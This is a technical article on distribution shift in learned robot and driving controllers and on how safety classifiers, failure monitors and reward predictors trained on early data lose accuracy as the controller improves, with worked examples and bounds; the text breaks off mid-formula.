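# Distribution shift in learned controllers and the classifiers trained on their early states

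## Controllers that learn, the states they visit and the classifiers that judge them

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later has to work on. A learned controller, a system that learned how to choose actions from data or by trial and error, can cause this shift by improving. When a legged robot that used to fall after two steps learns to walk, most of what its sensors record while walking is new. Engineers often add a second learned model to stop a controller's dangerous actions, forecast its failures or score its behaviour. Any such model is a classifier in a broad sense, even if it outputs a score. If it was trained on data from the controller's early days, it will later have to evaluate states that were rare or absent in those data. Its outputs for these states are sometimes reliable and sometimes not, so whoever runs the controller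 needs a way to tell which.

### States, policies and visits

A state is a description of the controller's situation at one moment: the angles of a robot's joints, say, or a car's speed and the distance to the car in front. An action is what the controller does next. A policy, written π, is the controller's rule for turning a state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action and on nothing further back. One step of it reads

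$$a_t \sim \pi(a \mid s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim T(s' \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The policy samples an action, and a transition rule T then gives the probability of each possible next state. In reinforcement learning, each step also has a numerical reward, and training tries to increase the total reward over time. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one attempt to open a drawer. A checkpoint is a version of the controller saved at one point in its training.

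A policy's visitation distribution is the share of time it spends in each state over many episodes. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write it as $d^{\pi}(s)$, where the superscript shows that it depends on the policy $\pi$. When the policy changes, the visitation distribution changes too, even if the transition rule stays the same, because different actions lead to different states.

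### Four kinds of classifier

A blocker takes in the current state and the controller's proposed action, then allows the action or replaces it. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, built one for agents learning Atari games. A person watched the early play and stopped any action that would have led to an outcome the researchers had declared catastrophic. The researchers recorded each state and action, along with whether the person had blocked the action, and trained a neural network to imitate those decisions. A miss, where the blocker passes a dangerous action as safe, allows an accident. A false alarm blocks a harmless action, and enough of them can make the task impossible to learn. Raising the threshold, the score above which the blocker steps in, reduces false alarms but increases misses. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and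 raising it until the agent can learn the game.

A safety critic also scores a state, usually together with a proposed action, but it learns from outcomes rather than a person's judgement. In *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020), the only raw signal is whether the robot has already failed, by falling or dropping an object. The critic's target for a step is 1 if the robot has failed. Otherwise, it is the critic's own estimate for the next state and the policy's next action, slightly discounted. Over many updates, high estimates spread back from the failure to the steps that led to it. For a simulated four-legged robot, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) uses a more direct label, which is 1 if no terminal event occurs within the next H steps and 0 if one does.

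Designs differ in how they respond to a high risk score. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) hands control to a separate recovery policy, which steers the robot back towards states of low estimated risk. A missed danger lets the robot carry on until recovery is no longer possible, while a false alarm sends it on a needless detour and keeps it out of states it might have learned from. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains the critic to overestimate the probability of failure, which should reduce misses but increase false alarms.

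A failure monitor scores an episode while it is still running. In the basic form, described in *Progress Probes P²* (2026), a function turns the observations and actions so far into one number, and an alarm goes off when that number first exceeds a threshold. Monitors vary widely in their inputs. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, use the internal activations of a vision-language-action policy (a robot policy that works from camera images and a written instruction) and the fraction of the time limit already used. *RoboMonitor* (2026) uses only the instruction and the camera images, so it can monitor a controller whose internal activations are inaccessible.

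The only label for training a monitor is often whether the episode succeeded. *ReAP* (2026) uses that label to set a target for every moment of the episode. The target stays at 0 throughout a successful episode and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one, so nobody has to mark where the failure began. If the monitor misses a failure, the robot completes the attempt and may break something. A false alarm interrupts a good run and takes up someone's time. Jadhav and colleagues aim for false alarms on 10% of successful episodes, which is still a lot of interruptions for a robot that runs many episodes.

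A reward predictor scores behaviour so that the controller can train on the score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a reward for each moment, assuming that the odds of a person preferring one clip grow exponentially with the difference between its total reward and the other clip's. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a general-purpose predictor for robots on more than a million recorded trajectories. Given a video and an instruction, it estimates progress and success frame by frame. Liang and colleagues point out that such models, once in use, often have to score trajectories far from their training data, including the failures a robot produces while exploring.

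A reward predictor misses a failure when it gives that failure a good score. (Papers on rewards call this a false positive, since "positive" there means success.) A miss does more harm than a single wrong score would suggest, because the controller trains on it. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a simulated robot's policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer as the reward predictor. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. Robometer had looked sound beforehand, with an AUROC of 0.850 on the starting policy's episodes. AUROC is the chance that a random success outscores a random failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Robometer's AUROC was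 0.539 when the only failures included were wrong-drawer ones.

A false alarm (a success that goes unrewarded) seems to do less harm than a miss (a failure that earns a reward), at least in robotics. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) flipped rewards at random and found that performance dropped sharply as more failures were rewarded, while leaving successes unrewarded did much less harm. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot learning to assemble a nut collected more and more predicted reward without ever completing the task. Results for language models are mixed. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) reports that over-rewarding does much more damage than under-rewarding at the same total noise. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a peak score of 0.896 with half of the correct answers unrewarded and 5% of the wrong ones rewarded,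 against 0.878 with the two rates swapped. Those figures come from a single random seed, and the paper concludes that its comparisons establish no general preference. How much more harm a miss does probably depends on the task and the learning algorithm.

### Training and deployment

The policy keeps changing during training. During deployment, people use the controller for its intended purpose, and in the simplest case the policy stays fixed. Levine and colleagues describe an extreme version of this separation, offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from a fixed dataset and acts in the world only after training. Ordinary online reinforcement learning repeatedly runs the newest policy, gathers experience and updates the policy, so each checkpoint has its own visitation distribution.

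The classifier need not be trained over the same period as the controller. The blocker of Saunders and colleagues learned from an initial period of human oversight, then took over from the human while the agent kept learning. The safety critic of Thananjeyan and colleagues learned first from previously collected examples of violations, then kept updating alongside the agent. Some controllers also keep learning after deployment. Jadhav and colleagues cite two robot systems, $\pi^*_{0.6}$ and Learning While Deploying, whose policies improve by reinforcement learning on data collected during deployment. Such a controller may never have a final checkpoint against which to validate a classifier.

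### Three ways the data can change

Covariate shift means that the distribution of states changes while the correct label for each state stays the same. For example, a driving controller might practise in a car park and later drive on the motorway. Driving two metres behind another car at 110 km/h is dangerous at any stage of training, but the practice data contain hardly any such states, so a classifier fitted to those data has to extrapolate.

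Concept shift means that the correct label for the same state changes. Suppose a car is doing 50 km/h with a stopped lorry 40 metres ahead, and the label is whether the drive ends in a collision. The label is yes under an early policy that brakes late, and no under a later policy that brakes at once. Srinivasan and colleagues faced this problem with their safety critic: if the training data include a random policy from the start of training, even a cautious action can look unsafe, because reckless ones follow it. They therefore trained the critic on the behaviour of policies that it already constrained. Any label that depends on the outcome can have this problem. Labels like those Saunders and colleagues asked of their overseer, who judged whether an action was unacceptable under all circumstances, should be much less affected. Concept shift needs a different repair from covariate shift because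 some of the old labels have become wrong, rather than just covering too few states.

When class balance changes, the dangerous share of the data rises or falls. For example, a novice driving controller might leave its lane on one drive in five, and a practised one on one drive in a hundred. Suppose the same monitor watches both, catching 90% of the bad drives and raising a false alarm on 5% of the good ones. About 82% of its alarms are real with the novice, but only about 15% are with the practised controller, although it separates good drives from bad equally well in both cases. An operator might reasonably start ignoring it. Ju and colleagues observe that a classifier that keeps training on fresh data can also forget kinds of failure it used to recognise, because unsafe events grow rarer as the policy improves and the training data drift towards safe examples.

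An improving controller can cause all three changes at once, and a drop in the classifier's accuracy is not enough to identify which of them caused it.

### Shift from the controller and shift from the world

The same drop in accuracy can also start outside the controller. Jadhav and colleagues list changes that happen around a working robot: the lighting changes, objects are swapped, a camera is knocked, and the gripper pads wear down. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) give a clear example from simulated diabetes care, where unchanged policies that had kept within safety limits during training frequently broke them on unseen patients.

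Policy-induced shift is a change in the data caused by a change in the controller. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from changes in the environment. They argue that ordinary learning is enough to explain why an updated policy produces data unlike the data it learned from, so this mismatch alone is not evidence that the environment has changed. They also say that inferring an unknown cause from observed data remains an open problem.

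The main practical difference is that engineers know when they update a controller and can often run the new checkpoint in simulation or under supervision before anything depends on it, whereas a camera can be knocked out of position without warning. The two sources of shift also overlap. In the real-robot tests of Jadhav and colleagues, each switch to a new task also brought in a policy with different weights, so the monitor was exposed to both changes at once. A classifier that intervenes also affects which states come next. Thananjeyan and colleagues describe their recovery mechanism as equivalent to giving the task policy a world with different dynamics. It follows that retraining such a classifier can change the visitation distribution even if the controller is unchanged.

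### A warehouse robot

In an invented numerical example of the simplest case, a robot learns to fetch goods in a warehouse with three zones. Early in training it rarely gets further than the loading dock, but once trained it spends half its time among the far racks. A classifier trained on the early data labels states as safe or dangerous, and its error rate within each zone stays fixed.

| Zone | Share of time, early | Share of time, trained | States misjudged |
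|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 90% | 20% | 1% |
| Aisles | 9% | 30% | 5% |
| Far racks | 1% | 50% | 40% |

The classifier's average error is 0.90 × 1% + 0.09 × 5% + 0.01 × 40% = 1.75% over the early visits. Over the trained robot's visits it is 0.20 × 1% + 0.30 × 5% + 0.50 × 40% = 21.7%, about twelve times as high. The classifier, the warehouse and the correct label of every state are unchanged, so the increase is due to covariate shift caused entirely by the controller.

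A test on early data would have given little warning. Out of 1,000 early states, about ten come from the far racks, and the classifier gets about four of those wrong. It makes 17 or 18 errors in total, so those four would attract little attention in the overall figure. The example is simpler than real cases because it has three distinct zones with known error rates. It also counts misses and false alarms equally, although a miss among the far racks could do far more harm. But it shows the basic problem that Saunders and colleagues pointed out in 2017 when they described their blocker, which is that judging a learner's actions is not a standard classification task because the distribution of states and actions shifts as the agent learns.

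## Estimating how far the visited states will move as the controller learns

In the warehouse example, the robot's later visits were known, but an engineer about to install a new checkpoint usually has only the early visits and must estimate the later ones. The engineer can easily compare the old and new policies' actions by running both policies on the same recorded states and counting how often their actions differ. It is harder to compare the states they will visit, because two policies that agree on 99% of their actions may visit nearly the same states or very different ones.

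### Why small changes in actions add up

Suppose the old policy always drives straight down the main aisle. The new policy does the same, except that at each step it turns into a side aisle with probability 0.01. After one step, 1% of runs have left the main aisle. How far the visited states move after that depends on the building's layout. If every side aisle brings the robot back one step later, the robot spends about 1% of its time in side aisles, however long the run. If the robot cannot leave a side aisle once it enters, about 37% of runs are still in the main aisle after 100 steps, and 5% after 300.

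In the building with dead ends, a single turn makes every later state new, even if the two policies agree on everything after it. Learning often has the same effect in a helpful direction, as when the legged robot no longer falls after two steps and so reaches states it had not visited before.

### A bound on the change in visits

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) starts from an identity credited to Kakade and Langford (2002), which expresses the difference between two policies' total rewards as an average over the states that the new policy visits. Those states are unknown until the new policy runs, so the paper proves a limit on how far the new policy's state visits can be from the old policy's.

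Their visitation distribution gives later steps less weight:

$$d^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, step 100 counts about 37% as much as the starting step. The L1 distance between two visitation distributions adds up the absolute differences in share over all states, so it is 0 for identical visits and 2 for visits with no state in common. The total-variation distance between two policies in a given state, $D_{TV}$, is half the same kind of sum over actions, and runs from 0 to 1. The bound is

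$$\lVert d^{\pi'} - d^{\pi}\rVert_1 \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)[s]\big].$$

The proof starts from the states that the old policy visits and lets the new policy choose one action in each. Where the new policy chooses differently, some of the probability lands in different next states. The total amount misplaced is at most twice the average action difference. This misplaced probability then moves on under the new policy, and its effect summed over the discounted future can be up to 1/(1−γ) times as large, which is 100 times at γ = 0.99. The proof makes no assumption about where the misplaced probability goes, so the bound must cover the case where none of it rejoins the old policy's path.

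With γ = 0.99 and an average action difference of 0.01, the bound is 2 × 0.99 / 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.98, and the largest possible distance is 2. The exact distance is about 1 in the building with dead ends, half the bound. In the building where side aisles lead straight back, it is about 0.02, a hundred times smaller than the bound. A bound of 1.98 is consistent with almost any distance, so it is no evidence that the visits will move far.

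If the correct label for each state stays the same, a classifier's average error can rise by at most half the L1 distance between the early and later state distributions. A small distance is therefore more useful than a large one, because it rules out a large rise in error. For the warehouse robot, the distance was 1.4, which permits a rise of 70 percentage points, but the actual rise was about 20.

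| Discount factor γ | Average action difference | Bound on L1 distance | Largest possible rise in classifier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 9 points |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.198 | 9.9 points |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 99 points |
| 0.995 | 0.071 | 28 | no limit |

The last row uses the training settings from Achiam and colleagues' experiments. They used a discount factor of 0.995 and limited each update to an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, of 0.01. This limit permits an action difference of up to 0.071. For the bound to fall to 2, the action difference would have to be about 14 times smaller, or roughly 0.005. Achiam and colleagues accept that updates small enough for their theoretical guarantees would be too small in practice.

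The bound averages the action difference over the old policy's states, so an engineer can compute it from existing logs before running the new policy.

The guarantee weakens over a series of updates, though. If each update has a bound of 0.198, the combined bound after eleven updates exceeds 2, and a classifier trained before all of them no longer has a guarantee. The bound is useless even for a single update if the controller outputs one exact steering angle. A policy that steers at 1.00 degrees and one that steers at 1.01 degrees never choose the same action, so their total-variation distance is 1, even if the two drives look almost identical.

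### Compounding error in imitation

Imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions, raises the same question of how far the visited states will move, because the imitator learns from states the expert visited but must act in states its own actions lead to. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the imitator's shortfall against the expert can grow with the square of the task's length.

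Suppose the imitator errs on a fraction ε of steps when tested on the expert's states, the task has T steps, and each error adds at most 1 to the loss. If an error affected only the step on which it happened, the expected loss would be at most Tε, which is 1 for ε = 0.01 and T = 100. But an error can put the imitator in a state the expert never visited, where it has no examples to go by and may keep erring until the end. This can begin on any of the T steps, with probability ε each time, and can add as much as T to the loss, so the expected loss could be as high as T²ε, which is 100 for the same values.

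No policy can lose more than 100 in 100 steps, so the quadratic bound is uninformative at these values. An imitator that errs on every step after its first mistake loses about 37 on average, which is well below 100 but far more than the 1 expected from testing it on the expert's states. Interactive methods such as DAgger, in which the expert labels states the learner reaches, reduce the growth in loss from quadratic to linear in the number of steps when the learner can easily recover from mistakes.

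Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that recordings alone can often do as well. They analysed imitators trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, they proved that

$$J(\pi^{*}) - J(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

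The left side is the expert's expected total reward minus the imitator's. R is the largest possible total reward for an episode, |Π| is the number of policies that training could choose from, n is the number of demonstrations, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The task length T does not appear in the bound, so if the only reward is a single point for finishing, a longer task does not loosen it. If every step can earn a point, then R = T and the bound grows linearly with T.

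The argument compares whole episodes instead of single steps. Until they first disagree, the imitator and the expert pass through the same states, so the probability of any disagreement is the same on the imitator's runs as on the expert's. A mistake can still ruin the rest of an episode, but the probability of making one anywhere in the episode has a limit that does not increase with episode length.

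The result has conditions. Quadratic growth can return if the policy has separate parameters for every step, although most practical systems use one network throughout. If the expert acts partly at random and every step can earn reward, the number of demonstrations needed may also grow with the square of the task length. The imitator must also be able to represent the expert's policy. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) covers the case where it can't, in which errors again compound quadratically for methods that learn only from recordings. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall stayed level or fell slightly as the tasks got longer, after they scaled rewards to the same total.

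Continuous actions are a harder case, since the guarantee needs the imitator to choose exactly the expert's action most of the time. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that an imitator can learn a smooth control rule to within a tiny margin and still never match it exactly. They then constructed a family of control problems that look harmless. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, with or without the expert in control. Even so, any method that learns only from the expert's recordings and returns a similarly smooth, deterministic policy will do badly on at least one problem in the family. Its error in use is at least proportional to

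$$\min\{1.05^{H}\,\varepsilon_n,\; c\},$$

where H is the number of steps, $\varepsilon_n$ is the error that a good method can reach on the expert's own states, and c is a cap that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor $1.05^H$ is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

The proof uses two machines, each with an expert that keeps it stable. The recordings are not enough to determine which machine the learner is controlling, and commands that stabilise one machine destabilise the other. In a simulation of such a system, sending no commands produced larger errors at first but eventually outperformed every learned policy, because its errors never accumulated.

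This worst case can be avoided. In the same simulation, policies that committed to four or eight actions at a time did better than policies that chose each action separately. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that ordinary imitation avoids the problem if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough spread of states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that adding noise of a fixed size to the expert's actions can provide that spread without repeatedly querying the expert.

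The two lines of work are compatible because they make different assumptions about the actions. They imply that task length alone is a poor predictor of shift. A long task may be no worse than a short one if the controller has a few discrete actions and one shared network. With continuous actions, much depends on whether the controller and the machine together damp or amplify small deviations.

### How long a deviation lasts

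Control theory has a direct way to express that damping. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, considers a neural network that learned from recorded data and now sends commands to a machine. The network's parameters differ from the best ones by an error $\tilde{\theta}$. The resulting shift in the machine's state is approximately

$$\Delta x \approx (I-\Phi)^{-1}\Lambda\,\tilde{\theta}.$$

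Λ converts the parameter error into a push on the state at each step. Φ describes how much of a deviation remains one step later, after the machine and the controller have responded. I is the identity matrix.

Suppose there is only one state variable, and the parameter error pushes it by 0.05 at every step. Each deviation is then Φ times the previous one, plus 0.05, so the deviation settles at 0.05/(1−Φ). At Φ = 0.9 the final shift is 0.5. At Φ = 0.99 it is 5, ten times as large, because the state recovers more slowly from the same push.

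A short test could easily miss the difference, because after ten steps the deviations are 0.33 and 0.48. The slower system needs several hundred steps to get close to 5. An engineer can learn more by nudging the state, in simulation or under supervision, and counting how many steps the deviation takes to halve. About 7 steps corresponds to Φ = 0.9, and about 69 steps to Φ = 0.99.

The factor 1/(1−Φ) has the same form as the 1/(1−γ) in the visitation bound because both sum the effects of a push that fades by a constant ratio. However, γ is a setting in the training objective, whereas Φ is a property of the physical system and its controller. Simchowitz and colleagues similarly show that if the learned policy keeps the system stable, its extra cost is at most a constant times 1/(1−ρ) times its error on the expert's states, where ρ is the rate at which disturbances fade. Their difficult cases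 arise because a learner that does not know the dynamics cannot ensure that its policy keeps the system stable.

For small differences, the same algebra should also work between two checkpoints if the change in parameters replaces the parameter error. It also gives a reason not to measure shift by how much the network's weights change. A network has far more parameters than the machine has control inputs, so many changes to the weights have no effect on the commands, while a small change in some directions can move the machine a long way.

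Lippi describes the analysis as local. It assumes that a conventional stabilising controller keeps running underneath the network, so that deviations fade. In the one-variable case, this means Φ is between −1 and 1. The analysis also treats Φ as roughly constant, but a large shift can take the machine into a region where Φ is different. That seems to have happened in Lippi's oscillator simulation, where most runs with a frozen network diverged. The analysis is also poorly suited to systems that switch abruptly, such as a walking robot when its foot hits the ground.

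### Data gathered while someone intervenes

Early data often come from supervised runs, in which a person or a blocker replaces some of the controller's actions. The recorded visits then belong to the controller and its supervisor together. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, bounded the difference between these visits and the ones the controller would make alone. They call the supervisor a teacher, with policy $\pi_t$, and the controller a student, with policy $\pi_s$. The mixture that actually acts is $\pi_b$:

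$$\lVert d_{\pi_b} - d_{\pi_s}\rVert_1 \;\le\; \frac{\beta\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_b}}\lVert \pi_t(\cdot|s)-\pi_s(\cdot|s)\rVert_1.$$

β is the intervention rate, between 0 and 1, weighted by how much the teacher and student disagree in the states where the teacher takes over. If the teacher never intervenes, β is 0 and the recordings show the student's own visits. Interventions in which both would have acted alike add nothing. A teacher who steps in mainly at moments of strong disagreement, as a safety supervisor presumably would, has a β well above the plain share of steps.

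Suppose γ = 0.99 and the teacher takes over on 1% of steps, each time with an action the student would never choose. The bound is again 1.98. Even rare interventions can therefore make the recordings a poor sample of what the controller will do alone, though 1.98 is an upper limit and the real difference may be small.

The theorem assumes that the decision to intervene depends only on the state. Blockers like that of Saunders and colleagues also use the proposed action, so the theorem does not cover them exactly. If the blocker has no memory, the bound of Achiam and colleagues applies instead, because the controller and blocker together form a single policy. In any state, this policy's action probabilities differ from the controller's by at most the probability of a block, so an engineer can use the average block rate as the action difference in the bound. Neither result covers a human supervisor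 who gets tired or becomes stricter after a near miss.

If a car has a guard that brakes whenever the gap to the next vehicle falls below ten metres, its recordings will contain hardly any gaps of five metres, and a failure monitor trained on them will learn little about such gaps. The labels also depend on the guard. In the recordings, a fast approach at twelve metres always ends safely, but only because the guard brakes, and the same state may end in a collision once the guard is gone. Removing the guard, or shortening the gap at which it brakes, can therefore cause both covariate shift and concept shift without any change to the controller's parameters. Recording both the proposed and the executed action at every step at least shows which parts of the data depended on the guard.

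### What to measure at each checkpoint

The theory identifies what makes a large shift possible, but the size of the shift in a particular system has to be measured. The most direct way is to divide the states into zones that matter for the task, using position, speed or distance to the nearest obstacle, and record the share of time each saved checkpoint spends in each zone. Every checkpoint should run for the same number of episodes from the same range of starting states. If the classifier will later work without a guard, these runs should be unguarded too, which usually means doing them in simulation.

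A simulator adds its own errors. Wibowo and colleagues review a formula for the relative probability of a whole trajectory under training and real conditions. At every step, the formula multiplies in a term for the policy and a term for the model's error. If a simulator overstates the probability of each transition in a 100-step path by 1%, it makes the whole path about 2.7 times too likely.

The L1 distance between two checkpoints is the sum of the absolute differences in their zone shares. Broad zones understate this distance because they hide movement within a zone, while very narrow zones make even two samples from the same policy look different. Comparing two random halves of one checkpoint's episodes shows how much of the distance is noise. The split should be by episode, because neighbouring steps within an episode are too alike to count as separate evidence.

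The distance between the states visited at successive checkpoints shows which update moved them. Their distance from the classifier's training data has to be tracked separately, because fifteen updates that each move the visited states by 0.1 may add up to 1.5 or may largely cancel out, and the successive distances are the same in both cases.

Zones chosen in advance can miss states that nobody expected, so it also helps to measure the share of late states that are far from every early state. To define "far", an evaluator can hold back some early episodes, find the distance from each of their states to the nearest state in the other early episodes, and choose a radius that covers 99% of those distances. If the distribution of visited states has not changed, about 1% of late states should have no early state within that radius. If the share is 30%, the classifier is extrapolating on those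 states. The result depends on the features used to measure distance. With raw camera pixels, for instance, a change in lighting may affect the distance more than a change in the gripper's position.

The classifier can be unsafe to use even when the count is low. If the far racks in the warehouse all look alike, the few early states recorded there could be close neighbours of every later one. The count would then hardly rise even though the classifier does badly in that zone, but the change would still show up in the visit shares.

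## Finding where a classifier trained early will be wrong

Measuring how far the states the controller visits have shifted does not show where the classifier makes its errors. Errors that appear as a controller improves have at least four causes. The early data may contain too few examples of the states the controller now visits. Dangerous actions may have become so rare that most alarms are false. The correct labels may have changed along with the policy. Training may also have led the controller into states that the classifier wrongly approves. These causes often occur together, but there is a separate test for each.

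### Too few early examples

The warehouse robot's classifier has a fixed error rate e(z) in each zone z, so its average error depends only on where the robot spends its time:

$$\text{average error under } \pi = \sum_{z} d^{\pi}(z)\,e(z).$$

As the robot learned, this sum rose from 1.75% to 21.7%. Almost all of the increase came from one zone, the far racks, whose contribution rose from 0.4 to 20 percentage points.

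Engineers usually check a classifier on a held-out set, which is data they did not use for training. If that data comes from the early robot, collecting more of it makes the estimate of 1.75% more precise but does not bring the average closer to 21.7%.

Splitting the results by zone helps somewhat. Suppose a sample of 1,000 states includes ten from the far racks, and the classifier gets four of those ten wrong. The 95% confidence interval for its error rate there is 12% to 74%. Weighting the zones by the trained robot's visit shares gives a later average error between 8% and 39%. An engineer would know that 1.75% was too optimistic, but not by how much. If the early robot had never reached the far racks, the held-out set would contain no information about them.

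Importance weights lead to the same conclusion. A far-rack state has a weight of 50, because the trained robot spends 50% of its time there and the early robot spent 1%. A dock state has a weight of about 0.2. These weights are so uneven that a few states dominate the weighted average. By the standard formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 early states are worth only about 38 states from the trained robot.

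A better test is to run the new checkpoint, in simulation or under supervision, and label some of the states it visits. About 100 labelled far-rack states, taken from different episodes, would measure the error rate there to within ten percentage points. The trained robot visits 100 far-rack states in every 200 states, whereas the early robot would need 10,000. If the errors are concentrated in zones with few early examples, the lack of examples is the likely cause. If they are just as common in zones that the early data covered well, the engineer should look for another cause.

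A classifier can be right even where it had few training examples. *GIFT* (2026), a paper on adapting robots to new conditions, warns that a learned reward may give arbitrary or misleading values to states its training data did not cover. An arbitrary value can still be right by chance, so a low count of early examples only helps the engineer decide where to collect labels first.

### Rarer dangers and more false alarms

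As with the practised driving controller, a larger share of alarms are false once dangers become rare, but the effect can be much stronger. In Saunders and colleagues' 2017 Pong experiment, one action in 166 was catastrophic while the agent was new, compared with around one in 100,000 once it had learned to avoid such actions. Suppose a blocker catches 99% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 1% of safe ones at both stages.

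| Per million proposed actions | 1 in 166 dangerous | 1 in 100,000 dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions blocked | 5,964 | 9.9 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 60 | 0.1 |
| Safe actions blocked | 9,940 | 10,000 |
| Share of blocked actions that are dangerous | about 38% | about 0.1% |

The blocker lets far fewer dangerous actions through at the later stage, because the agent proposes fewer. But only about one in a thousand of the actions it blocks would be dangerous. For half of them to be dangerous, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a blocker that never blocked anything would be 99.999% accurate.

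To test for this cause, an engineer can measure the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately at each checkpoint. If both stay level while the share of alarms that are justified falls, the change in class balance explains the fall, and the classifier is no worse than before. The false-alarm rate is easy to measure because safe actions are plentiful, but the detection rate takes longer. If a blocker misses none of 300 dangerous actions, the engineer can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1%. At the Pong rates, a new agent would attempt 300 dangerous actions in about 50,000 steps, and a trained one in about 30 million. Early recordings therefore provide dangerous examples much faster, but only of the kinds of danger a new agent gets into.

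The mix of failures can change too. This affects even AUROC, which does not depend on the overall share of failures. In the drawer task of Luo and colleagues, a failed episode either opens the wrong drawer or fails in some other way, and the reward predictor's AUROC splits exactly into

$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{other}},$$

where λ is the share of failures that open the wrong drawer. For the starting policy, λ was 17%. The AUROC against other failures was 0.914, and its weighted average with the 0.539 for wrong-drawer failures is the 0.850 that made the predictor look sound. After training, wrong-drawer episodes made up about 34% of failures. At that share, the overall AUROC would be about 0.79 even if the predictor ranked each kind of failure exactly as well as before. Reporting AUROC separately for each kind of failure avoids this confusion.

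### Labels that depend on the policy

As an example of concept shift, suppose a classifier predicts whether a car will crash within the next ten seconds, and the state is a wet bend at 80 km/h. A novice might crash in 60 of 100 such cases and a skilled driver in 2. A classifier trained on the novice's drives would estimate the risk at 60%, which is right for the novice but thirty times too high for the skilled driver.

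Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, make this dependence explicit. They define the reward at time t as

$$r_t = P_{\pi}(S = 1 \mid o_0, \ldots, o_t),$$

where S is 1 if the episode succeeds and the o's are the observations so far. The subscript π marks the dependence on the policy. Their model, eVTA₀, learns this probability backwards from the final outcome, much as the safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues does. They prove that an idealised version of this procedure recovers the correct probability. That probability belongs to the policy that produced the recordings, so the proof does not make the estimates correct for a later policy.

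Reweighting the old states cannot fix such labels. If the skilled driver enters the wet bend ten times as often, each old recording of the bend gets a weight of 10. The 100 recordings then count as 1,000, of which 600 end in a crash, so the estimated risk is still 60%.

Reweighting can work when the labels do not depend on the policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies reward models that learn which of a language model's answers people prefer. Those preferences are about the answers, so they stay valid when the language model changes. The paper shows that fitting the reward model to the original policy's answers makes its parameter estimates inconsistent for the updated policy. Retraining with importance weights corrects this. In summarisation and chatbot tasks, retraining only once every few policy updates was enough to clearly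 outperform the baseline methods.

In principle, weights can also correct policy-dependent labels if they account for everything that happened after the state, including each later action. A recording in which the novice happened to brake like a skilled driver would then count for more. However, the ratios for the individual actions are multiplied together. If the skilled driver is 10% more likely than the novice to take each of 100 recorded actions, the weight for that recording is about 14,000, so it can outweigh thousands of others.

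An engineer can test whether labels depend on the policy by starting the old and new policies from the same states. In a simulator, the engineer can save some early states, run both checkpoints from each one many times, and compare how often they fail. With the wet bend, 100 runs of each policy would easily reveal the difference between failure rates of 60% and 2%. On a real robot, people can return the objects to roughly the same positions. The states should come from zones that the early data covered well, so that a lack of examples cannot explain the classifier's errors.

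### Errors that training makes common

A learning controller repeats whatever earns reward. If it occasionally reaches a state that a reward predictor wrongly scores highly, training makes that state more common. Training can also make a dangerous action more common if a blocker fails to stop it and the task rewards the action or its consequences.

A standard formula describes how strong this effect is. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus a penalty β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy π₀. The best policy then gives each trajectory τ a probability proportional to

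$$\pi_{\beta}(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

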